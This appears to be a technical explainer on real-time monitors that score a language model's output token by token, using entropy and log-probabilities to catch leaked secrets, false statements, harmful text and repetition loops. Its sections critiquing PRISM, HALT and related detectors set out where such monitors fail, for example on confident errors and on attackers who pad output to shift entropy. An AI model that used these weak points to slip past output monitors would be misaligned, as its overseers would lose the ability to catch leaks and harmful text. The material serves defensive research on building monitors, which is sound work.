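# Token-level risk scoring during text generation: using entropy, log-probabilities and trends to pass, sanitise or halt output

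## How a language model writes, and where a monitor can step in

Token-level risk scoring is a way to supervise a language model while it writes. A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before producing each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A second program, the monitor, can use these probabilities as they appear to compute a risk score, which is a running estimate of how likely the output is to be or become unacceptable. Depending on the score, the monitor passes the text, sanitises it by altering or masking part of it, or halts generation.

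A monitor that uses the model's own probabilities is attractive mainly because it needs little extra computation. The model has to compute the probabilities anyway, whereas a second model that checks the text needs its own hardware and time. But the probabilities only measure how likely the model is to produce one continuation rather than another. They don't directly measure whether that continuation is true, harmless or fit to show to a stranger. The monitor therefore works only to the extent that the probabilities differ between unacceptable and acceptable text.

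### One turn of the loop

A model given the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is" receives it as a list of tokens and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Mistral-Small-3.1 has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, which is typical of recent models, according to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025). To keep the arithmetic simple, we will assume that only two tokens have any chance of coming next, "Canberra" with a logit of 2.2 and "Sydney" with a logit of 0.

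Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that are positive and add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\,l_i/T}}{\sum_m e^{\,l_m/T}}$$

Here $l_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the temperature $T$ controls how random the writing is. With $T=1$, "Canberra" gets $e^{2.2}/(e^{2.2}+e^0)$, which is 0.90, and "Sydney" gets 0.10. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 sharpens the distribution to about 0.99 and 0.01, and raising $T$ to 2 flattens it to 0.75 and 0.25.

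The model then draws a token at random, weighted by probability. At temperature 1, it draws "Canberra" nine times in ten. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token, according to Google Cloud's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, a guide to the settings of the company's Gemini models. Operators can also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw, for example with a setting called top-P. In Google Cloud's example, top-P is 0.5 and three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first two add up to 0.5, so the third is excluded.

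The program then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the loop until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. The loop never goes back to correct an earlier token. If "Sydney" is chosen, every later token depends on text that includes it, and the model may well go on to describe the parliament building there.

### Log-probability and entropy

The log-probability of a token, written $\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it given all the preceding text. With natural logarithms, "Canberra" has a log-probability of −0.105 and "Sydney" one of −2.303. A value close to zero means the model assigned the token a high probability, and a strongly negative value means the sampled token was unlikely. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes too small to compute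 with reliably. Logarithms avoid this problem by turning the product into a sum.

Entropy describes the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is the average negative log-probability of all the tokens that could come next, each weighted by its own probability. For the Australian example this gives 0.90 × 0.105 + 0.10 × 2.303, or 0.325. The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural; Moslonka and colleagues use bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. An even split between the two cities would give 0.693 nats, the maximum for two tokens. Normalised entropy divides by that maximum, so the example comes to 0.47 on a scale from zero to one. For a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens the maximum is 11.8 nats.

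Entropy is fixed before the draw, so it is 0.325 nats at this step whichever city is drawn. Log-probability depends on the result, and is −0.105 for one city and −2.303 for the other. A monitor that uses only entropy therefore cannot distinguish the true sentence from the false one here. Other measures, such as the gap between the two most likely tokens, are computed from the same distribution.

Moslonka and colleagues point out that common software for running models, including OpenAI's interface, typically returns log-probabilities computed at temperature 1, whatever the sampling temperature. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, "Sydney" comes up about once in 80 attempts, yet the monitor still receives a log-probability of −2.303 for it instead of −4.41, the value at that temperature. They regard this as an advantage, because a score built on the raw distribution keeps its meaning when an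 operator changes the temperature. However, a monitor can also report high uncertainty at a step where the sampler would pick the same token almost every time.

### The monitor's place in the loop

The monitor does its work between the computation of the distribution and the release of the token to whoever is waiting for it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, break the job into parts that fit almost any design. The monitor reads a signal $s_t$ at each step, which might be a log-probability or the verdict of a second model. It compares the signal with a threshold, and the first crossing is the alarm. Something then has to happen: their examples are stopping the generation, calling in a stronger checking model, or asking a person to look. Their signal measures safety, so the alarm comes when it falls too low. With a risk score $r_t$ and a threshold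 $\tau$ the same rule reads

$$t_{\text{alarm}} = \min\{\,t : r_t > \tau\,\}$$

and if the score never exceeds $\tau$, the text passes.

The rule is short because it leaves the hard questions to other parts of the system. The signal is always a proxy for expert review. Schirmer and colleagues describe the ideal as a panel of human experts who review each output, but no panel can keep up with a model that writes dozens of tokens a second.

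A monitor's position also limits what it can do. A monitor inside the generation software can act before a token is added to the text and so prevent later tokens from building on it. A monitor that receives the stream over a network from another company's model can only hold text back, mask it or close the connection.

### Four ways for an answer to go wrong

A monitor may have to catch several kinds of failure. One is a leaked secret, as when a user asks a support assistant about a connection error and the reply includes the database password from the assistant's instructions. Another is a false statement, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney". A third is a harmful answer, as when a user asks for a story about a poisoner and the reply contains a working recipe for the poison. A fourth is a repetition loop, as when a summary reaches "the committee agreed that" and then repeats the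 same phrase until it hits the length limit. Google Cloud advises developers whose model doesn't stop generating to raise the temperature to 0.1 or more. With some randomness, the model may pick a less likely token, which can break the loop.

These failures differ in how clear their onset is, meaning the token where the unwanted content starts. The onset is obvious for a password and for the false sentence, where it is the word "Sydney". For the poison recipe, someone has to judge whether the onset is the first ingredient or the sentence that leads up to it. A loop has no visible onset on its first pass, because a phrase that appears once is ordinary prose.

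### Checking at the end, or at every token

The older method lets the model finish, then judges the whole answer. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, call this full detection. They explain that a service that shows text as the model writes it must either risk showing users harmful text before withdrawing it or hold everything back until the check is done. At fifty tokens a second, holding back a 600-token answer leaves the screen empty for twelve seconds, plus the time for the check. The service also pays for every token the model writes after the harmful text begins.

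Withdrawing text helps even less when the output goes to another program. A person may not have reached the offending line yet, but a program that runs commands as they arrive will already have run them. Removing the text afterwards can't restore a deleted directory or recover a password sent to an outside server.

Checking at every token, which Li and colleagues call partial detection, avoids both problems but has drawbacks. If the signal comes from an external checking model, that model has to do a second forward pass, a full run of its own calculation, at every step, whereas log-probabilities need almost no extra computation. The monitor also has less evidence when it judges half a sentence than when it judges the whole page, and it has many more opportunities to be wrong. If acceptable text sets off an alarm at one token in a thousand, independently each time, the monitor will interrupt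 45 per cent of acceptable 600-token responses. Real alarms cluster, which lowers the figure, but a false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response.

Checkers built for whole answers tend to stop harmful output late when they are run on fragments, because they were trained on complete texts. Li and colleagues note that several available tools work this way, encoding the growing text afresh at each step. They built the streaming content monitor, a small model that processes each new token as it arrives and is trained on labels for individual words as well as whole responses. An operator sets how many tokens the monitor must mark as harmful before it ends the generation. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful output. The monitor reached a macro F1 score above 0.95 (an accuracy measure averaged over the harmful and harmless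 classes, where 1 is perfect) after processing, on average, the first 18 per cent of a response, which is about level with checkers that read the whole answer.

The 18 per cent figure is encouraging, though it probably overstates the method's performance slightly. The monitor reads the user's prompt as well as the response, and in the paper's dataset of 29,000 exchanges, nearly 99 per cent of harmful responses answer a harmful prompt, compared with 37 per cent of harmless responses. Much of the evidence is therefore available before the model starts writing. Only 160 harmful responses answer harmless prompts, where the monitor would have to detect the harm from the response alone.

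Some commercial models are already checked during generation. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.6*, classifiers for cyber and biological misuse run while the model produces its output, and generation can pause for several seconds while they review it. Users may therefore still have to wait, but partway through the answer instead of before it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a monitor for misaligned behaviour that runs asynchronously. According to *Using GPT-6*, generation continues without waiting for the monitor's verdict, and alerts follow when necessary.

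### What the monitor can see

How much of this an operator can build depends on their access to the model. A monitor with access only to the text can search for patterns that look like passwords, count repeated phrases, or send the text to a guard model, a separate model trained to judge whether text is acceptable. The streaming content monitor is of this type because it needs no data from inside the model it monitors.

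With top-K log-probabilities, the monitor also receives the log-probabilities of the K most likely tokens at each step. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main interface, describes the output a developer can request as each token of the answer with its log-probability, plus a list of alternative tokens with theirs. Moslonka and colleagues give the maximum number of alternatives for OpenAI's interface as 20. Even 20 tokens out of 131,072 usually hold most of the probability. Across 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1, the ten most likely tokens left out a median of less than 0.01% of the probability. That median reflects ordinary steps, where the model is confident, and more is left out at the uncertain steps a monitor is meant to detect.

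Full access means access to the complete probability distribution and the hidden states, which are the vectors of numbers the model computes at each token before it calculates the probabilities. The company that runs a model always has full access, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters for download.

For outside customers of the largest companies, the middle level is disappearing. OpenAI tells developers to remove the log-probability and temperature settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still offer "none", but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra do not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only settings from "low" to "max". Customers can therefore get log-probabilities from OpenAI's cheaper models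 if they switch reasoning off, but they cannot get them from Astra.

Software written for OpenAI's interface can call Anthropic's Claude models through a compatibility layer. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores both log-probability settings and always leaves the corresponding field in the reply empty. Claude models from version 4.7 on also reject any temperature below 1.

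Google once promoted log-probabilities for Gemini, announcing them on its cloud platform, Vertex AI, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. A user later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that requests to two Gemini 3 models had started failing that day with an error. On the same forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug or a decision, and was told that the system was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 returns them, because Google Cloud tells developers in its migration guide to remove temperature and the related sampling settings but does not mention log-probabilities.

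Anyone who wants to score risk from a model's own probabilities is thus mostly limited to open-weight models, a few older or cheaper commercial ones, and models they run themselves. Moslonka and colleagues, for example, designed their method for customers who see only a few log-probabilities, but tested it on Mistral, Falcon and Phi models they ran on their own machines.

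## Measures of uncertainty at a single token

A next-token distribution has tens of thousands of entries, and a monitor has to reduce them to a few numbers before it can compute a risk score. Some of these numbers depend on which token the sampler drew, while others depend only on the distribution. We will compare them using two example distributions over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, of which only four have nonzero probability. The four probabilities are 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 in the spread distribution, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 in the sharp one.

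### The chosen token

The simplest measure is the log-probability of the chosen token. With the sign reversed it goes by the name of surprisal:

$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

If the sampler draws the most likely token, surprisal is 0.36 nats in the spread distribution and 0.03 in the sharp one. If it draws the second token, surprisal is 1.61 and 4.61 nats, respectively. An unlikely draw therefore stands out most when the model assigned nearly all the probability to another token.

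The rank of the chosen token is its position when the tokens are ordered from most to least probable, counting from zero. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026), a detector of false statements, uses rank as one of five measures computed at each step. Rank does not show how probable a token is. The second token has rank 1 in both distributions, although the two surprisals differ by 3 nats. But rank can distinguish between tokens that have the same log-probability. A token with a probability of 0.05 has rank 0 if it is the most probable of hundreds of plausible words, and rank 2 if it is a distant third behind two strong candidates.

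The rank is useless at temperature 0 because it is always zero. Shapiro and colleagues avoid this problem because they mostly score text that the model did not write. They feed an existing response through Llama 3.1 8B and record the probability the model gives to each token, a procedure called teacher forcing. The rank then shows how far the text departs from what Llama would have written. The average rank was 2.13, and about 2 per cent of tokens fell outside the 19 most likely alternatives.

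### The whole distribution

Entropy is 0.87 nats for the spread distribution and 0.17 for the sharp one. Raising $e$ to these powers gives the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty, 2.4 and 1.2 respectively. Unlike surprisal, entropy can indicate a problem even when the sampler then draws the most likely token.

In practice, entropy is only slightly better than the chosen token's probability. *TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting whether Qwen2.5-7B's answers were correct on four question-answering tasks. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly picked correct one (0.5 is guessing). Scoring each answer by its worst token gave an average AUROC of 0.735 for entropy and 0.717 for probability. Averaging over all tokens gave 0.734 and 0.716. Adding up the log-probabilities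 instead gave 0.758, so how the tokens were combined mattered more than which of the two measures was used.

Entropy also works better at some positions than at others. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025), it was the best of the tested measures at distinguishing the first token of a false passage from the tokens that follow, but it worked less well further into the passage. This is probably because once "Sydney" is in the text, the words that follow from it are easy to predict.

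*PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), a monitor for leaked secrets, computes normalised entropy at every token by dividing the entropy by its maximum possible value. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens the maximum is 10.37 nats, so the spread distribution scores 0.084 and the sharp one 0.016. A score of 1 would require all 32,000 tokens to be equally likely, which hardly ever happens in a working model, so most real scores are close to 0. The score also depends on vocabulary size, and with 131,072 tokens the spread distribution would score 0.074.

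PRISM combines normalised entropy with the probability of the three likeliest tokens in a measure of concentration, which Tapwal and colleagues call "divergence":

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{H}{\log |V|}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_1 + p_2 + p_3)$$

Here $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The top three tokens hold 0.95 of the probability in the spread distribution and 0.99 in the sharp one, and $c$ is 0.93 and 0.99 respectively. The spread distribution has five times the entropy of the sharp one, but their scores differ by only about 0.05. Dividing by log 4 instead, the maximum entropy for four tokens, would have given scores of 0.66 and 0.93.

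The squeeze does limited harm in PRISM, because training rescales every feature to the same spread before fitting weights, but it would be a problem for an operator who sets a threshold on $c$ by hand. The top-three term has a different weakness, which rescaling can't fix. A distribution of 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.01 also puts 0.99 on the top three tokens, and its $c$ is 0.94, so the formula rates a three-way tie as slightly more concentrated than a distribution with a clear favourite at 0.70.

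On the 195 tasks used to develop PRISM, normalised entropy averaged 0.094 in outputs that leaked a secret and 0.183 in clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.14 in each group. The difference is statistically significant, but it is less than two thirds of a standard deviation, so the groups overlap far too much for entropy alone to separate them.

Tapwal and colleagues back the measure with a theorem. If a model gives one token a probability of at least $q$, its entropy cannot exceed

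$$h(q) + (1-q)\log(|V|-1), \qquad h(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$$

The function $h$ is the entropy of a choice between two options. For $q = 0.9$ and 32,000 tokens, the normalised limit is about 0.13, although the paper prints 0.153. The leaked outputs average less than that, and the paper takes this to confirm that the models were reproducing secrets with more than 90 per cent probability per token. The theorem doesn't support this inference, because it shows only that a high probability on one token keeps entropy low. Entropy can also be low when no token reaches 0.9. The spread distribution, for example, has a normalised entropy of 0.084, and its most likely token has a probability of 0.70.

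### The chosen token's rivals

Alternatives entropy leaves out the chosen token $c$, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and takes the entropy of the result:

$$H_{\text{alt}} = -\sum_{i \neq c} q_i \log q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_c}$$

Alternatives entropy shows whether the probability left over from the chosen token is concentrated on one alternative or spread over many. In the Australian example from the previous section, "Sydney" is the only alternative to "Canberra", so alternatives entropy is zero. The measure doesn't show how much probability the alternatives hold in total. When the sampler draws the most likely token, alternatives entropy is 0.87 in the spread distribution and 1.10 in the sharp one. The sharp distribution scores higher because its three alternatives are equally likely, even though together they hold only 3 per cent of the probability.

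An exact identity links this measure to full entropy:

$$H = h(p_c) + (1-p_c)\,H_{\text{alt}}$$

The uncertainty about the next token equals the uncertainty about whether it will be $c$, plus the uncertainty about which other token it will be if it is not $c$, multiplied by the probability that it is not $c$. For the spread distribution, this is 0.61 + 0.30 × 0.87, which again gives 0.87.

The last of HALT's measures is the change in two-way entropy from one token to the next:

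$$\Delta_t = h(p_{c,t}) - h(p_{c,t-1})$$

Shapiro and colleagues describe two-way entropy as a comparison between the chosen token and its most likely alternative, but their formula compares the chosen token with all the others in the top 20 combined. For a step from the sharp distribution to the spread one, with the most likely token drawn each time, the formula gives a rise of 0.48 and comparing only two tokens gives 0.47. The results differ more when there are many unlikely alternatives. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.40 and its most likely alternative has 0.05, the two-way entropy is 0.67 by the formula and 0.35 by the description.

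Two-way entropy is also symmetric, giving the same value for probabilities p and 1 − p, so it is misleading on its own. In the sharp distribution, it is 0.06 when the model draws a token with a probability of 0.01 and 0.13 when it draws the most likely token. The unlikely token therefore appears more certain, so a monitor also needs the token's log-probability or rank.

HALT's remaining measure is the average log-probability of the K most likely tokens. A lower average indicates a more concentrated distribution, because a dominant token leaves very little probability for the rest. The average is −1.99 for the spread distribution and −3.46 for the sharp one. Shapiro and colleagues write the opposite, that a high average indicates a concentrated distribution. *TERMINATOR* (2026), a method for ending a model's reasoning early, reverses the sign of the same average and correctly treats higher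 values as more confident. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) computes a similar quantity during generation and stops the model when the moving average falls too low. HALT learns the direction from data, so the misstatement does not affect its results, but a hand-written rule that followed it would raise alarms at the most confident steps.

| Measure | Spread distribution | Sharp distribution |
|---|---|---|
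| Log-probability, likeliest token drawn | −0.36 | −0.03 |
| Log-probability, second token drawn | −1.61 | −4.61 |
| Rank, second token drawn | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Normalised entropy, 32,000 tokens | 0.084 | 0.016 |
| Probability of the top three | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| PRISM's concentration | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Alternatives entropy, likeliest token drawn | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Alternatives entropy, second token drawn | 0.46 | 0.11 |
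| Two-way entropy, likeliest token drawn | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Average log-probability of the four tokens | −1.99 | −3.46 |

### Estimating entropy from the top K

Entropy and the measures built on it require the whole distribution, but many monitors receive only the top $K$ log-probabilities. The total probability of all tokens outside the top $K$ is the missing mass, $\varepsilon$. There are three common ways to handle it.

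Moslonka and colleagues sum $-p\log p$ over the K available tokens. HALT rescales the K probabilities to sum to one before computing the entropy. *Think Just Enough* (2025) does the same and uses the result to decide when a model has reasoned enough. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which locates errors in text that GPT models transcribe from images, treats all the remaining probability as one extra token. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) does this too and calls it an "other" token.

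Suppose an interface returned only the top two tokens of the spread distribution, so that $\varepsilon$ is 0.10. The plain sum gives 0.57 nats, rescaling gives 0.53 and the bucket gives 0.80, against a true value of 0.87. The reason is an identity that Meng, Zhao and Run (2026), in *AdaKP*, use to analyse the error:

$$H = h(\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat H_K + \varepsilon\,H_{\text{tail}}$$

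Here $\hat H_K$ is the rescaled estimate and $H_{\text{tail}}$ is the entropy among the missing tokens. The bucket method omits only the third term, and is at least as accurate as rescaling whenever the missing mass is no more than $1/K$, or 5 per cent for K = 20.

All three estimates are underestimates. Rescaling gives an underestimate because cutting off the least likely tokens and rescaling the rest can only sharpen a distribution. Meng and colleagues prove that rescaling underestimates only when $\varepsilon \le 1/K$, and suggest that this can fail when one high-probability token lies outside the list, but a token with that much probability would be on the list.

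The size of the error varies by step. Meng and colleagues show that rescaling loses at most $\varepsilon \log|V| + h(\varepsilon)$. With 5 per cent missing and a vocabulary of 150,000, that is about 0.8 nats, more than the difference between the spread and sharp distributions. The loss reaches this limit only if the tail is spread evenly over the entire vocabulary, so it is usually much smaller. Moslonka and colleagues derive a tighter limit for a sampler that considers only the 50 most likely tokens. With K = 20 and 5 per cent missing, this limit is 0.32 nats for the plain sum. At the median step they measured, almost no probability is missing, so the error is negligible even for the full vocabulary.

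### The entropy production rate

Moslonka and colleagues average the plain sum over all $T$ tokens of an answer and call the result the entropy production rate, or EPR:

$$\text{EPR}_K = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,t}, \qquad s_{k,t} = -p_{k,t}\log p_{k,t}$$

Here $s_{k,t}$ is the contribution of the k-th likeliest token at step $t$, whichever token the sampler drew. In the spread distribution the contributions are 0.25, 0.32, 0.15 and 0.15, so the runner-up adds more than the favourite. EPR treats all ranks alike. The weighted version, WEPR, learns a weight for each:

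$$S_t = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\, s_{k,t}$$

The score for a whole answer is the average of $S_t$ plus a second weighted sum of the largest contribution each rank made anywhere in the answer. The second sum is meant to catch brief spikes that averaging would hide. With K = 15, the detector learns only 31 parameters, using logistic regression on answers that a judge model has labelled correct or incorrect. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 95.7 per cent of 1,333 answers.

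The tests used four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. The table shows the range of AUROC across these models, next to results for two earlier methods: HalluDetect, which also learns from token probabilities, and SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten answers to the same question.

| Test | SelfCheckGPT | EPR | HalluDetect | WEPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.70–0.81 | 0.75–0.81 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.82–0.86 |
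| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 0.59–0.66 | 0.63–0.68 | 0.63–0.72 | 0.65–0.73 |
| Financial report, missing context | 0.64–0.80 | 0.73–0.91 | 0.81–0.89 | 0.82–0.94 |

WEPR beat EPR in all twelve combinations of model and test, and came first overall in eleven. It takes about 80 microseconds per score, while SelfCheckGPT takes at least ten seconds. The learned detectors were trained only on TriviaQA, but that explains little of the drop on WebQuestions, because EPR, which has no training, also falls by 12 points on average, compared with 15 for WEPR. The financial test is a different and probably easier problem. Its 50 questions come from a single 81-page report, and the detector has to tell whether the model had the relevant pages when it answered.

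$S_t$ is the useful part for a live monitor, because the sigmoid function can turn it into a score between zero and one as soon as a token appears. The paper describes this score as a risk, but its training label is 1 for a correct answer, so a high score should mean confidence, and the risk is one minus the score. The evidence is also thinner at the token level, because the weights come from labels for whole answers and the only direct check is that annotators from the laboratory found the token scores acceptable in 78.1 per cent of 334 samples. Moslonka and colleagues report that uncertainty about phrasing can cause false alarms, particularly at the start of an answer. A false claim that the model has learned firmly may cause no alarm.

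### How much each log-probability adds

HALT offers the most detailed test of how many log-probabilities a monitor needs at each token. It is a small neural network that reads log-probabilities token by token, and it does much better than models that receive only averages over the response. Shapiro and colleagues trained versions that read the top K log-probabilities per token, with different values of K, on data from Llama 3.1 8B. They tested these versions on 8,114 responses covering ten kinds of task, and also measured how much probability the top K tokens hold in twelve models.

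| K | Overall F1 | F1 averaged over task types | Probability held by the top K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.593 | 0.546 | 57–65% |
| 5 | 0.635 | 0.556 | 88–98% |
| 10 | 0.658 | 0.604 | 93–99% |
| 15 | 0.661 | 0.612 | 94–99% |
| 20 | 0.670 | 0.630 | 95–99.7% |

A single log-probability per step already gives most of the performance. Beyond K = 5, the remaining tokens hold little probability, yet overall F1 still rises by 0.035, so the pattern of small probabilities must be useful to the detector. The step from K = 15 to 20 adds more than the step from 10 to 15, so the table doesn't quite support Shapiro and colleagues' conclusion that performance levels off near 20. Moslonka and colleagues found a plateau at 8 to 10. This difference probably arises because WEPR uses $-p\log p$, which is almost zero for a tiny probability, whereas HALT uses the log-probability itself, which is a large negative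 number.

The same experiment shows what the engineered measures contribute. With only the 20 raw log-probabilities, HALT scores an overall F1 of 0.616. Adding the average log-probability brings it to 0.618, alternatives entropy to 0.647, rank to 0.657, top-K entropy to 0.660 and the change in two-way entropy to 0.670. With the five measures alone, HALT scores 0.638.

All five measures are computed from log-probabilities the network already has, so they add no new evidence and only save a small network from computing them itself. The gain at each step also depends on the order in which the measures were added, so the steps do not rank them. Top-K entropy seems to add just 0.003, but it was added after alternatives entropy, and by the identity above the two differ only through the chosen token's probability. A separate analysis of which inputs most influence HALT's output ranked alternatives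 entropy first and the chosen token's log-probability ninth, with no input dominating.

Entropy can fail badly when used alone, outside such a network. Shapiro and colleagues also scored responses by their average top-K entropy, which is nearly the same as EPR. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, the AUROC was 0.37, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Other models wrote those responses and Llama only scored them, which may partly explain why the result is so far below EPR's AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81 on trivia. But the false answers tended to have lower entropy than the faithful ones, so a monitor that treated high entropy as a warning would have tended to rank faithful answers as riskier than false ones.

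## Which failures show up as low or high uncertainty

High entropy was a warning sign on trivia questions but not on RAGTruth. The warning sign also depends on the kind of failure, because unwanted text can be either more or less predictable than ordinary prose. An operator has to look for low entropy to catch a password copied from the prompt, which is very predictable, and high entropy to catch a guess at an obscure date.

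### Copied secrets and repetition loops

Leaking a secret from the context can show up as low uncertainty. Suppose an assistant's instructions contain the password "tR7mQ2xK9p". To someone who has never seen it, each character could be any of 62 letters and digits, which is 4.1 nats of uncertainty. A model with the password in its context can copy it, and after "tR7m" hardly any other continuation is plausible, so the entropy of the next-token distribution falls close to zero. Some security scanners search finished text for high-entropy strings, but they measure the randomness of the characters, which is high for this password. A random-looking string that the model predicts with near certainty is probably a copy.

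Entropy may not fall at the first character of a credential, because the model could still be about to write a placeholder or a refusal. In one leak that Tapwal and colleagues show token by token, the model reproduces the credential from about token 16 to token 30, and normalised entropy drops below 0.254 at about token 20 and below 0.153 at about token 23. Credentials in their test data are typically 8 to 12 tokens long, so a delay of four tokens from the start would release a third to a half of a typical credential. However, a single trace is weak evidence for the usual delay.

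A repetition loop also tends to lower entropy, because the model is copying its own earlier output. Many words could follow "the committee agreed that" the first time it appears, but after several copies, another copy is the most likely continuation. Adding up surprisal doesn't reveal the loop either, because near-certain tokens add almost nothing to the total.

PRISM checks for repetition in the text itself by setting a flag whenever the next token already appears among the previous five. This detects a repeated four-token phrase but misses a repeated 20-token sentence, apart from chance matches on words such as "the".

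### What the entropy bound proves

PRISM's upper limit on entropy follows from the identity for alternatives entropy. If the copied token has probability $p$, then

$$H = h(p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{alt}} \le h(p) + (1-p)\log(V-1)$$

because the entropy of the other $V-1$ tokens is greatest when they are all equally likely. The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to $p$ is

$$\log\frac{1-p}{p\,(V-1)}$$

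which is negative whenever $p$ is greater than $1/V$. The limit therefore falls as $p$ rises, so its value at $q$ holds for every $p$ of at least $q$.

For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and $q = 0.9$, the limit is 0.325 + 0.1 × 10.37 = 1.36 nats, or 0.131 when normalised. For $q = 0.8$, it is 2.58 nats, or 0.248 when normalised, but the paper gives 0.254.

Under this theorem, a secret copied with probability 0.8 per token can still have higher entropy than typical clean text, although Tapwal and colleagues call the theorem a proof that entropy must collapse when a model reproduces a memorised string. Ordinary text also has low normalised entropy, averaging 0.183 for clean outputs in their data, and the theorem's limit falls below that average only when $q$ exceeds about 0.86. In practice, the remaining probability usually falls on a few tokens, which keeps entropy well below the limit.

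A model can also copy text exactly without giving each token a high probability. At temperature 1, a model that gives each token of a 20-token secret a probability of 0.8 reproduces the whole secret in about 1 per cent of attempts. At temperature 0 it reproduces the secret every time, even at 0.4 per token, as long as no other token is more likely.

This weakens Tapwal and colleagues' corollary that an attacker who keeps entropy high must accept a lower probability for each token of the secret, and therefore a longer or less accurate copy. At temperature 0, a lower probability doesn't necessarily make the copy less accurate. The corollary also leaves out attackers who insert padding or noise to change the entropy directly.

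### Why low entropy does not prove copying

The converse of the theorem is false, as the spread distribution from the previous section showed. An even choice between two tokens is a clearer counterexample, with a normalised entropy of only 0.067, about half the limit for $q = 0.9$. A distribution of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12 has a normalised entropy of 0.094, the same as the average for leaked outputs in PRISM's data.

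Only a much lower entropy guarantees that one token dominates. If no token has a probability above 0.9, the lowest possible entropy is $h(0.9)$, which occurs when two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Normalised entropy must therefore be below 0.031 to guarantee that some token has a probability above 0.9.

A highly predictable token may still be harmless. A model can reproduce a standard software licence or a famous quotation almost word for word, and much routine code is nearly as predictable. After `for i in range`, an opening bracket is almost certain. A user may ask a coding assistant for pages of such text.

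If entropy in PRISM's leaked and clean outputs followed bell curves with the measured means and standard deviation of 0.14, low entropy would detect leaks with an AUROC of 0.67. A threshold halfway between the means would catch 62 per cent of leaks and flag 38 per cent of clean responses. Lowering the threshold to flag only 5 per cent of clean responses would reduce the share of leaks caught to about 16 per cent.

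These figures are rough, because entropy can't be negative and the standard deviation is larger than the leaked mean. Most leaked outputs probably lie close to zero, with a few far above it. But the overlap still rules out the simple approach that Tapwal and colleagues describe, in which PRISM intervenes when entropy falls below the limit for $q = 0.8$, because the average clean output is already below that limit. PRISM's published algorithm instead applies its thresholds to a score that combines entropy with other evidence, such as text that looks like a credential.

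### Uncertain and confident errors

Entropy tends to be high when a model makes a false statement because its training data contained little about the subject. For the date of a minor treaty, for example, the model may spread probability over a dozen years, and whichever year the sampler draws is likely to be wrong. But if the training text often repeats a misconception, the model may give the wrong answer a probability of 0.98, which makes entropy as low as it is for a well-known fact.

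An entropy threshold can't distinguish a confident error from an equally confident correct answer, because entropy doesn't depend on which token has which probability. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 and "Sydney" 0.02. Swapping the two values makes the likeliest answer false but leaves entropy unchanged, along with the likeliest token's log-probability and rank and the concentration of the distribution.

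Even a perfectly calibrated model makes confident errors, because 2 per cent of the statements it makes with a probability of 0.98 are false. If it makes 800 statements at 0.98 and 200 at 0.60, it will make about 16 confident errors and 80 uncertain ones. A monitor that flags everything at 0.60 catches the 80 uncertain errors but also flags 120 true statements. It cannot separate the other 16 errors from the 784 true statements that have the same probability. An overconfident model would make more errors at 0.98.

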